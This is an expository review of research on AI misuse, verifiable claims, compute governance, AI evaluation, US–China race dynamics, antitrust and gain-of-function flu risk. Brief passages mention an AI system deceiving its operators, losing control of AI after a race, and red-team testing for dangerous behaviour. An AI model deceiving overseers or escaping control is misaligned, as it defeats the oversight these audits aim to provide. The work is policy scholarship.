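When *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was published in 2018, its authors knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. A survey of attendees at Black Hat, a computer security conference, had found that 62 per cent expected one within a year. As the report broadly predicted, criminals and governments have since used AI in cyberattacks, and cloned voices and machine-written messages have become common tools of fraud. It is hard to establish how much of today's cybercrime depends on AI, partly because, as the report noted, a scam email looks much the same whether a person or a program wrote it.

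The physical forecasts have held up less well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, lists basic housework among the physical tasks that AI systems could not yet do with a robot body. The cleaning robot that passes for one of a building's own is therefore still fiction, well after the five years that *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* considered. The paper had warned that much of robotics was moving slowly, and it never claimed that every scenario would come true. It also noted that Islamic State was already attacking with cheap drones steered by hand, a danger that did not depend on AI.

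Faked video has spread much as the report expected. The report mentions the first "deepfakes", which put one person's face on another's body and appeared while it was still being written. It also predicted that forgery would help liars dismiss real evidence, because a politician caught on a genuine recording could call it a fake. But it acknowledged uncertainty about how far automated propaganda changes opinions, and the spread of convincing fakes does not resolve that uncertainty.

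The report gave no probabilities for these forecasts, so they cannot be given a Brier score. Some were also very safe, such as the forecast that malicious use of AI would grow as AI became more common, as happened with electricity and telephones. The report is more useful as an account of why attacks would change than as a set of predictions. It also left out unintended harm, including the effects of competition between developers, which other Cambridge researchers have studied.

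Its boldest suggestion was that AI researchers might sometimes delay or withhold results, as security researchers do until a company has fixed a flaw. Brundage and colleagues worried that companies would use this as cover for ordinary commercial secrecy, so they asked anyone who withheld work to explain why publicly.

### Checking what a developer claims

When AI developers publish less, outsiders have to take more on trust. A second workshop, in April 2019, addressed this problem, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) drew on it to propose ways of checking developers' claims. Five of the report's 59 authors led it as equals, including Avin and Belfield, who both had posts at CSER and the Leverhulme centre.

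A shorter version, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), followed in the journal *Science*. It had twelve authors, with Avin as the corresponding author. Two of the centre's main funders, the Isaac Newton Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation, supported his work. This makes the paper the most clearly Cambridge-led of the publications described here.

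More than 80 organisations had adopted ethical principles for AI by 2019. The 2020 report compares such principles to an aircraft manufacturer's advertising. Airline passengers rely on laws, engineering standards and institutions that make crashes rare, rather than on the manufacturer's word that it cares about safety. The report recommends that AI developers make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that could turn out to be false and that people can test against evidence. For example, somebody could check the claim "Our system gave no dangerous advice in these 5,000 medical conversations", whereas "Our system is safe" is too vague to test.

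Checking a developer's claims about an AI system is difficult because the developer holds most of the evidence and often has good reasons not to publish it. The records may contain trade secrets or patients' details, and the system could be dangerous if misused. A developer with something to hide can give the same reasons. Academics who want to repeat an experiment may not have enough computing power, and rival companies risk breaking competition law if they share information about safety.

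The two publications describe several remedies, each of which has its own difficulty.

| Remedy | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | An independent auditor examines private records and reports whether the claims are true | Somebody has to pay, and the auditor needs good reasons to be honest |
| Audit trail | Developers record their data, tests and decisions in a standard form | Most uses of AI had no such standard |
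| Red team | Experts attack the system as an enemy would | Few people have the skills |
| Bounty | Developers pay outsiders who find bias or safety faults | A fair price is hard to set, and some faults will escape notice |
| Incident sharing | Developers report failures, anonymously if necessary | The company that reports bears the cost, while everyone gets the benefit |
| Measuring computing power | Developers account for the computing behind a project | There was no common way to measure it |
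| Secure hardware | Chips protect data and help to prove which software is running | It slows the work, and new chips may need new designs |

Some of this had already started on a small scale. In July 2021 Twitter offered a bounty to researchers who could find bias in the way it cropped photographs. The Partnership on AI, an organisation of companies and charities, had begun a database of AI incidents, and researchers had classified more than 100 of them. Most of the database's material was already public, however, and outsiders most need to hear about the failures that companies have not disclosed.

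Privacy is a weaker reason for refusing scrutiny than it appears. Brundage and colleagues explain this with a survey in which people flip a coin before answering a sensitive question, such as whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Those who get heads answer truthfully. Those who get tails flip again and let the second coin decide whether they answer yes or no. If a share *p* of the people have cheated, the expected share who answer yes is:

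*p*/2 + 1/4

If 40 per cent answer yes, then *p* is about 30 per cent. The researchers learn roughly how common cheating is, but a yes from any one person proves nothing, because a coin may have produced it. "Differential privacy" applies the same idea to computer records, adding just enough randomness to hide individuals while keeping the overall pattern.

Secure hardware also has drawbacks. In one experiment cited in the report, researchers trained an image-recognition program inside a protected part of an ordinary processor. Each pass through the data took 12.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and accuracy fell from 92.4 to 90.8 per cent. Those losses might be acceptable when training on medical records, but developers train the largest systems on specialised chips, for which this protection was much less advanced.

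### Who has to agree to be checked

Brundage had moved to OpenAI by 2020, and several of the other authors worked there or at Google. Insiders know which checks are practical, but they may prefer mild ones. The report makes ten recommendations, and the only one aimed squarely at governments is to fund more computing power for academic researchers. It also recommends a task force to study options for third-party audits.

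The conclusion goes further, saying that regulation will be necessary to make developers provide evidence for important claims. It also concedes that the easiest claims to check tend to be narrow, while the public cares most about broad ones, such as whether a system is safe. People may not bother to check even when they can, and if a check does reveal a false claim, those whom the system harms may lack the power to do anything about it. The remedies would therefore work well only if somebody could compel developers to use them.

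The European Union has moved partly in that direction. Avin and colleagues noted in Science that the European Commission's proposed AI law included incident sharing, audit trails and third-party auditors. The resulting AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to look for "systemic risks". The Commission published its proposal before the Science article appeared, so the article cannot have inspired it. The 2020 report came before the proposal, but similarities between the two would not show that the report influenced the Commission.

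A legal duty to evaluate a model is stronger than a recommendation because a developer cannot simply decline. It still differs from an independent audit, because if the developer runs the tests and reports the results, outsiders still need to check them.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that buyers still can't tell responsible AI from AI that only appears responsible, and so don't reward companies that take more care. It proposes independent certification that would combine existing checks into one signal. A certificate is easier to use than a long audit report, but it makes the auditor's honesty more important, since few customers will check the evidence behind it.

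### Computing power as a point of control

The Science article left out the 2020 report's three proposals on hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) focuses entirely on hardware and examines how governments could use computing power, or "compute", to govern AI. Cambridge's contribution to this paper came mostly from other centres. Belfield was one of three corresponding authors but was listed under the Leverhulme centre. Avin was the only one of the 19 authors listed under CSER, and his place near the end of the list suggests a smaller contribution.

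Developers need data, algorithms and compute to build an AI system. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and somebody who copies them takes nothing away from the original owner. A chip can only be in one place at a time. Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make compute easier to govern:

- Detectability: training a leading system takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity.
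- Excludability: a supplier can refuse to sell or rent chips to somebody.
- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and measure the computing they do.
- Concentration: a few companies dominate several essential steps in designing and making the chips.

These properties support three uses. The first is visibility, or knowing who is building what. Governments could require cloud companies and developers to report large training runs, or keep an international register of chips. The second is allocation, or influencing who gets compute and for what purpose. A government could give more of it to medical research or to countries that have little. The third is enforcement. Chips could have physical limits on how many can work together, or a very risky training run could need permission from several parties, so that no company could start it alone.

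Governments had already begun to use compute in this way by subsidising chip factories and restricting exports to competing countries. Many of the other ideas still needed basic research. The authors disagreed about which were desirable, so the paper mostly lists options rather than proposing a programme.

Mani and colleagues treated this concentration as a weakness when they studied the volcanoes near Taiwan's chip factories. Spreading factories across more countries would make the chip supply safer, but governments would have to monitor more places, and anyone trying to evade controls would have more places to buy chips. Neither paper weighs the danger of a disrupted supply against the danger of evasion.

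Quantifying compute is also complicated. In 2020 Brundage, Avin and colleagues complained that developers had no standard way to report the compute they used. Chips can do the same calculation with more or fewer digits of precision, so a simple count of operations may mix less demanding ones with more demanding ones. A project may also build on a model that somebody else has already trained, which makes it unclear whose compute to count. Officials can measure compute well enough to spot an enormous project, but they will find it harder to enforce an exact limit.

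### Cheaper training and other limits

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that progress in algorithms and hardware could weaken controls on compute. Suppose, for illustration, that training a model with a dangerous ability takes 100 units of compute, and a government requires developers to report every training run of at least that size. If better methods halve the compute needed each year, a developer could produce the same ability with 50 units after one year, without having to report the run.

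The government could lower the threshold to 12 units, but it would then supervise many universities and small companies that pose no danger. That would conflict with the paper's first recommended safeguard, which is to leave small-scale computing alone.

However, the largest developers can use the better methods too. In the third year, a run of 100 units would achieve what once took 800, so new abilities should still tend to appear first where there are the most chips. Regulators who watch those places may see a dangerous ability a few years before everyone can afford it. On this view, controlling compute gives people time to prepare defences but cannot permanently stop an ability from spreading.

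According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, much of the recent improvement on complex tasks has come from "reasoning systems", which break a problem into steps and compare possible answers. This takes extra computing power each time someone uses the system, so a rule that covers only training would miss part of what makes the system capable. Regulators would also have to monitor how people use chips after training, which would bring them closer to customers' private business.

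Sastry and colleagues take seriously the threat to privacy and the danger that a few officials or companies might gain too much power. They recommend research into monitoring that protects privacy, regular reviews, and controls only where waiting until harm occurs would be too late. They also admit that some specialised systems could be dangerous but need so little compute that monitoring large data centres would not detect them. Strict controls would also encourage smuggling and give excluded countries a reason to build their own chip industries, which could erode the concentration of chip production on which the whole approach depends.

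### What a test can tell an auditor

An auditor with full access to an AI system still has to decide how to test it. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 125 papers on AI testing and found six traditions whose researchers often ignored one another's work. The review belongs to CSER's sister centre, the Leverhulme centre, which all four authors gave as their Cambridge address.

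The best-known tradition is benchmarking, in which researchers give different systems the same questions and compare their scores. This is fair and easy to repeat, but the questions may end up in the training data, and developers may raise a system's score without improving much else. In a second tradition, which its practitioners call "evals", researchers look for dangerous behaviour, often by having a red team try to provoke it.

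An average score and a red-team test can give opposite impressions of the same system. Suppose that an assistant handles 9,990 out of 10,000 risky requests safely. Its average of 99.9 per cent is excellent, but a red team would want to know whether any of the ten failures reveals a trick that works every time. Burden and colleagues point out that regulators and businesses both talk about "capability evaluations", though regulators want to know whether a system is safe to release and businesses want to know whether it can do a particular job. The AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring what a model can do and for finding its risks.

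Other traditions include studies of AI's effects in real use, such as whether it makes workers more productive, and attempts to measure the underlying abilities that explain a system's scores. Measuring these abilities can help predict which tasks a system will do well. For example, two systems might each get half the questions on a test right, one by answering all the easy ones and none of the hard ones, the other by succeeding and failing at random. A user could rely only on the first, and only for easy work.

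*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), for example, uses test results to estimate each system's level on eight broad abilities, with a range of uncertainty for each estimate. Google's two Gemini 3 models scored highest overall, but the systems had similar strengths and weaknesses. They did well on language and general knowledge, and worse on planning and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. An employer could compare a profile like this with the demands of a job, which a single overall score would not allow.

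Low scores also need careful interpretation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites earlier work by Burden and others for the view that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A failed test might therefore mean that the system can't do something, or only that the test didn't elicit a proper attempt. The second possibility would worry an auditor looking for dangerous abilities.

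The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that existing tests do not reliably show how systems will perform in real settings. This gap limits what the audits proposed in 2020 could achieve on their own. Even if an auditor confirmed that a developer had run every test properly and reported every score honestly, a hospital considering buying the system might still not know whether it was safe to use on a ward.

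## AI races, cooperation and the split between present and future harms

A developer that expects a rival to overtake it has less reason to wait for an auditor. CSER studies this pressure mainly through AI: Futures and Responsibility, a programme it shares with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh directs the programme, which lists three tasks on its website: understanding how AI might have extreme or long-lasting effects, finding ways to steer those effects, and working with governments and companies to put the ideas into practice.

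### Talking about a race, running one and winning one

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and people in American technology and defence circles began to warn of a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished three dangers: talk of a race, which could do harm even if nobody was racing; an actual race, which could do more harm; and the possibility that somebody would win it.

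Talk of a race makes foreign researchers look like opponents and caution look like weakness. It can also cause the race it describes. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Although the United States was ahead, it went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles.

An actual race would tempt developers to neglect safety and could lead to conflict between states. Winning would also be dangerous, because one group would hold overwhelming power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh doubted that many governments or companies could be trusted with that power, and even a trustworthy government may lose the next election.

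*Racing to the precipice*, which Bostrom and two colleagues wrote at FHI, presents an earlier model of why racing teams might neglect safety. Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by skipping precautions. In the simplest case, there are two teams, and both know how far apart they are. Let *s* be the leader's chance of a safe result and *L* its lead, measured so that a team gains 1 by dropping every precaution. Enmity, *e*, is 0 for a team that would be equally happy if its rival built safe AI, and 1 for a team that considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

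The trailing team can win only by cutting its own precautions to just below *s* − *L*, which is then roughly its chance of a good outcome. Accepting defeat is worth (1 − *e*) × *s* to it. It has no reason to cut corners if defeat is worth at least as much as winning, so the most careful the leader can safely be is:

*s* = *L* / *e* (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of a safe result is 40 per cent. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises it to 80 per cent. The model therefore gives some support both to improving relations with China and to keeping America well ahead. Disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams and, surprisingly, when the teams know more about each other. These results assume that the first powerful AI determines the whole outcome, which may be false.

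The role-playing games that Avin helped to create suggest how an AI race could turn violent. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), states that were behind often started a conflict near the end of the game to stop a rival from locking in its power and values, even when that rival had worked hard on safety. Players representing companies were the most reckless. Those representing China usually took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States, though this is evidence only of how the players imagine China.

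Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even if the right country wins, it might lose control of the AI, in which case no government would have the power that countries were racing to gain.

### Is China racing?

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. It challenges the story that the United States and China are racing towards an AI system that would give the winner a decisive and lasting advantage. He thought this story could be self-fulfilling, because if American leaders believe it and accelerate, Chinese leaders have a new reason to do the same.

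Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* presents the evidence about China. The article is based on a follow-up paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, one of whom wrote the article. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need to do.

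Spending is further evidence of this. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in private funding rounds and its stock market launch, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a technology like electricity more than a superweapon.

A secret project would not appear in published plans, but the chips and electricity it needed would be hard to hide for long. There is fairly good evidence that the Chinese government was not making an all-out attempt to build AGI when Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues studied the question.

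It is weaker evidence about what Beijing would do next, and the opposing case is strongest here. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, say openly that they want to build AGI. DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months after OpenAI released its first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI, and a government can still move quickly after a late start. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, criticises Washington's strategy but accepts that the competition is real.

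Those who want to stay ahead also fear losing the race more than moving too fast. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that if China drew level in AI, it could use its industrial base to gain military superiority. Vice President Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. On this view, a country that slows down alone gives up its lead without making anybody safer, because someone elsewhere will still build the dangerous system. A large lead, by contrast, gives a country time to be careful, as in the FHI model.

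That last argument assumes that the leader will use its lead to be more careful. Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, has said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not quite match its users'. A government that believes this will probably keep racing even when it is well ahead. The lead may also be short. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that discoveries in AI leak so quickly that a leader who speeds up tends to speed up competitors too. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. This shows that the competition is real, but also that getting ahead for a time may not achieve much.

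The disagreement depends on whether China would race if America held back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concedes that racing might be justified against an opponent who was certain to race, but considers that certainty implausible and argues that deterrence and cooperation can influence the opponent's choice. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the situation as a "trust dilemma", in which both sides would prefer mutual restraint but neither wants to be the only one restrained. If so, it is very important that each side can verify that the other is holding back.

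An American approach to the AI race would also be hard to define, because people who want to beat China disagree about how to do it. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Amodei opposed selling advanced chips to China, while Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, saw an opportunity to spread American technology around the world.

### Calls to slow down

By July 2026 some researchers were asking for an agreed slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for the United States and China to spread the move to superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year, and to verify that both comply.

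On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match that commitment, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. But Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump saying in the same month that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

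Trump nevertheless met Xi Jinping, and on 25 September the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Race rhetoric did not prevent the talks, though a strong version of Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument might have predicted that it would. It may still limit what they can achieve. An incident channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it does not require either country to slow AI development.

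### Misunderstandings and real conflicts

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and three colleagues from Cambridge and Beijing had examined the obstacles to such talks in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They argued that people often underestimate how much of the mistrust between East Asia and the West comes from misunderstandings rather than fundamental disagreements.

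One of their examples was China's social credit system. Many Western accounts described a single score that the state gives every citizen, based on constant surveillance. In reality, the system was a patchwork of local trials, blacklists and records of whether people and companies had obeyed court orders and regulations. Someone could still object strongly to this system. Such errors last partly because far fewer Western researchers read Chinese than Chinese researchers read English. They suggested translating important documents and exchanging researchers, among other remedies.

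Other conflicts are real, and translation will not settle them. Governments disagree about how closely a state may watch its citizens and how much individual privacy should count against social order. The 2020 paper gave two reasons why cooperation might survive these disagreements. Countries do not need common rules for every use of AI, and they can sometimes agree on a practical measure without agreeing on the values behind it. China and the United States could have quite different rules on facial recognition, for instance, and still both want to keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear missiles.

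This is reasonable, but better understanding does not always increase trust, because two governments that understand each other perfectly may still want control of the same technology. The paper's remedies would help most where a government has misread its rival's intentions, which may be the case with AGI.

### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

Ending the rivalry with China would not end the race between American companies, a point Ó hÉigeartaigh makes in the title of *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. The obvious remedy is for the companies to agree to be careful, but this could conflict with competition law, which exists largely to stop companies from agreeing not to compete.

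In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua, a lawyer, and Haydn Belfield of CSER examined how competition law, mainly that of the European Union, applies to cooperation between AI companies. They considered many forms of cooperation, including mutual audits and OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI and start helping it. Some of these could expose the companies to legal action even if their motives were good.

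European law prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and it specifically mentions limits on production and technical development. An agreement can still be lawful if it passes four tests:

- it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit
- the restriction is necessary to achieve it
- enough competition remains.

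Two European cases show how differently regulators can treat agreements between competitors. In 1999 the European Commission allowed makers of washing machines to agree to stop producing their least energy-efficient models. The benefit was easy to measure, and the companies still competed on price and quality. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust fumes better than the law required.

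AI companies that told each other about a dangerous flaw would have a good chance of passing all four tests, provided they didn't discuss prices or product plans. An agreement to wait six months before training a larger model would be much less likely to pass. It would directly limit technical development, and customers would wait six months longer for a better product in return for a reduction in risk that nobody can measure well.

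American law could be even less favorable. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. It held that defendants cannot justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Supporters of a slowdown believe something similar about competition in AI.

Amodei's proposals therefore carry different legal risks. A company can invite evaluators in on its own, but coordination on speed needs careful legal design or help from governments. A law requiring every developer to wait would remove the need for a private agreement, or a legislature could create a narrow exemption. Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of a broader exemption, since the largest companies could use "safety" as a pretext to agree on standards that smaller rivals can't afford.

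### Present harms and future ones

Coordination is also difficult among people who want to regulate AI. Some work on harms already happening, such as biased software that refuses people jobs or benefits, while others worry mostly about systems that do not exist yet. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh called this division a mistake. A method for explaining a program's decisions could help a rejected job applicant today and an engineer checking a much more powerful system later. Institutions built for present problems will also shape how governments deal with future ones.

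Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone found in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon and for how long its effects will be felt, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. For example, if a dictatorship used today's facial recognition to make itself impossible to overthrow, the technology would be current but the effects could be extreme and last for generations. People who divide the field by date will struggle to place this case, and each camp may leave it to the other. Whittlestone then led a University of Cambridge project on such cases, studying how AI short of human level could have extreme and lasting effects.

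Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, a co-author of *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, suggested in 2021 that the camps could cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons and don't try to reconcile them. The countries behind the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did something similar in 1948 when they agreed on a list of rights, though they would never have agreed on where rights come from.

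A law could require developers to let independent testers examine an AI system before release. A civil rights lawyer might support it because testers may find that the system treats black applicants unfairly. A researcher who fears losing control of AI might support it because testers may find that the system deceives its operators. Neither has to persuade the other, and together they have a better chance of getting the law passed.

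The two sides start to disagree over the details. The researcher wants the law to cover systems trained with enormous computing power. The program that worries the lawyer may be small enough to run on an office computer, so that threshold would exempt it. Parliament could cover both, but suppose the regulator can afford 40 inspections a year and each side wants 30. How to divide them depends on the reasons for regulation that everyone had politely avoided discussing.

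Critics think this competition is already under way and that future risks are getting more attention than present harms. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that governments set up task forces on hypothetical systems while workers and people under surveillance rely on inadequate laws. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions, objects that treating superintelligence as inevitable puts it above democratic governance, corporate accountability and environmental limits. Both complaints can be true even if the future danger is real, because ministers have limited time to deal with either problem.

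Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms, in experiments published in 2025 with more than 10,000 people. Those who read headlines about AI destroying humanity became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Concern about one therefore does not seem to reduce concern about the other. The experiments did not measure research grants or parliamentary time, where giving more to one agenda can more easily leave less for the other.

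Both agendas lost in at least one important case, when Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The order required developers to report on safety, and it also dealt with civil rights, labour and discrimination. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defended the revocation by saying the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same.

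## Biological risk

The centre opened its seminar series in early 2015 with a debate about whether one kind of flu research was too dangerous to do. Researchers in the Netherlands and the United States had altered H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely passes from person to person, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, argued that a laboratory accident could start the kind of pandemic the work was meant to help prevent. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist and a co-author of the original H5N1 study, defended the research. The White House had paused funding for such experiments in 2014.

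### Two thousand deaths per laboratory-year

Lipsitch estimated the expected number of deaths by multiplying together the chances of each step from a laboratory infection to a pandemic and the number of people the pandemic would kill. He and Inglesby had published the estimate a few months earlier in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). The accident rate came from American records for 2004 to 2010, which showed four infections in high-security laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years (a laboratory-year is one laboratory working for one year).

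Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch experiments, disputed the result. The inputs below are taken from *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, where he restated them before arguing against them.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody catches the virus, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| The infection spreads out of control | 5% | 60% |
| Share of 7 billion people who catch it | 24% | 38% |
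| Share of those infected who die | 1% | 60% |
| Expected deaths per laboratory-year | About 1,700 | About 1.9 million |

*Gain-of-Function Research* reports the published range as 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths. The small differences are presumably due to rounding. The article also gives the lowest death toll as 2 million, but this is probably an error for 20 million, since 2 million would produce only 200 expected deaths. In the low case, a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills about 17 million people. That averages 1,700 deaths a year, although in nearly every year nobody dies.

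Lipsitch told Hebden that the research would be too dangerous even if his estimate was off by a factor of 1,000. That could mean as few as two expected deaths per laboratory-year, which might be acceptable for work that saves thousands of lives. The argument therefore also depends on how large the benefits are. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, had proposed a test drawn from the Nuremberg Code on medical research, under which the benefits must outweigh the risks and there must be no safer way to get them.

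Smith thought the benefits were large. He argued that governments can't decide sensibly whether to spend millions on stockpiling antiviral drugs or culling poultry without knowing how close a natural virus is to spreading between people, or how well existing vaccines would work against it. Lipsitch had already countered this in Scientific American, writing that methods for predicting pandemics were largely untested and had never identified a dangerous strain before it caused a pandemic.

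### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier started from the same accident records and concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to another person far less often than once every 33 billion years. If he is right, the risk of even a pandemic that killed 1.6 billion people would add only about one expected death every 20 years.

He pointed out that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he started with a rate below one infection per 70,000 person-years. He then lowered his estimate further for each safeguard at his laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected to every step.

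| Reason for lower risk | Fouchier's reduction | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, training, staff working in pairs | 10 times | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3 times | Many of the workers in the accident records already had such protection |
| Antiviral drugs after an accident | 5 times | Somebody has to notice the accident, and the drugs have to work on an altered virus |
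| Treated staff give off less virus | 100 times | 5 to 8 times, at best |
| Quarantine | 100 times | Arbitrary, and useless if nobody notices |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 times | The studies were meant to reveal the danger to people |

Multiplied together, these steps cut the risk by a factor of nearly three million. Multiplying them is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, but drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the accident. If one accident in ten goes unnoticed, those two measures together reduce the risk about tenfold, instead of the 500-fold that Fouchier's figures imply.

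Lipsitch and Inglesby also described three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory, believing it was harmless. The people exposed were elsewhere, without vaccines, sealed cabinets or any reason to be careful. This is the most damaging objection to Fouchier's estimate, because no equipment in the first laboratory would have protected them.

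The absence of recorded virus infections is weaker evidence than it looks. By a standard statistical rule, if no infections occur in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15 per cent. That is close to the 0.2 per cent that Fouchier rejected. His starting rate was also based on everyone with permission to enter a laboratory, however rarely they went in. Records of hours worked at one American institute suggest a risk of about 1 per cent per full-time year, more than 600 times his figure.

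Fouchier had a stronger case against the upper end of Lipsitch's range. The 60 per cent death rate covers only laboratory-confirmed infections, and people with mild illness seldom get tested. Also, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, none of the infections in the American records spread to another person. But the low estimate of about 2,000 deaths is easier to defend than either 1.4 million deaths or 33 billion years, because it already assumes that only 1 per cent of patients die and that 95 per cent of infections go no further.

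Fouchier's last argument also weakens Smith's case. If a virus adapted to ferrets is usually harmless to people, the experiments are safer but also less informative. Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that one altered strain in four was dangerous to humans. Expected deaths would then fall by three-quarters, to 500 per laboratory-year in the low case. But health officials who used the results to decide which natural viruses to worry about would pick the wrong one at least three times out of four.

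A small yearly risk also adds up. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) reports that 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses of this kind in 2017. If they all continued for 20 years, the chance of at least one pandemic would be about 3 per cent at Lipsitch's lower rate of 0.01 per cent per laboratory-year, and 24 per cent at his higher rate of 0.1 per cent. Better data on accidents would narrow the range. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), by Ritterson and Casagrande, whose firm assessed these experiments for the American government, calls for more basic research on how to prevent accidents.

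### Two scans of biological engineering

The centre has led two horizon scans of biological engineering.

| | 2017 scan | 2020 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27, from Britain and the United States | 38, from 13 countries |
| Issues proposed | 70 | 83 |
| Issues discussed at the workshop | 34 | 41 |
| Issues chosen | 20 | 20 |

Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, found that biology was becoming a branch of information technology. A scientist can email a genetic sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. This helped one manufacturer produce ten million doses of flu vaccine within a month of receiving a sequence. But a hacker who altered a file could cause a laboratory to unknowingly make something harmful. Several of the other issues concerned who would own the new tools and who could afford the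 treatments.

In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) gave more attention to climate change and funding. Their participants worried that military, industrial and philanthropic funders are less accountable to the public than civilian government agencies, which could apply to the centre's own donors. They also warned that governments might use advances in brain chemistry to make people more obedient, and that police use of chemicals that act on the brain could weaken the ban on chemical weapons.

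Some of the issues from the 2017 scan had already arisen by the second. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in November 2018 (Kemp and colleagues date this a year too late). Scientists improved photosynthesis in plants, which then grew about 20 per cent more biomass in the field. Many developers of Covid-19 vaccines adapted "platforms", reusable designs they had built for other diseases such as flu and Ebola.

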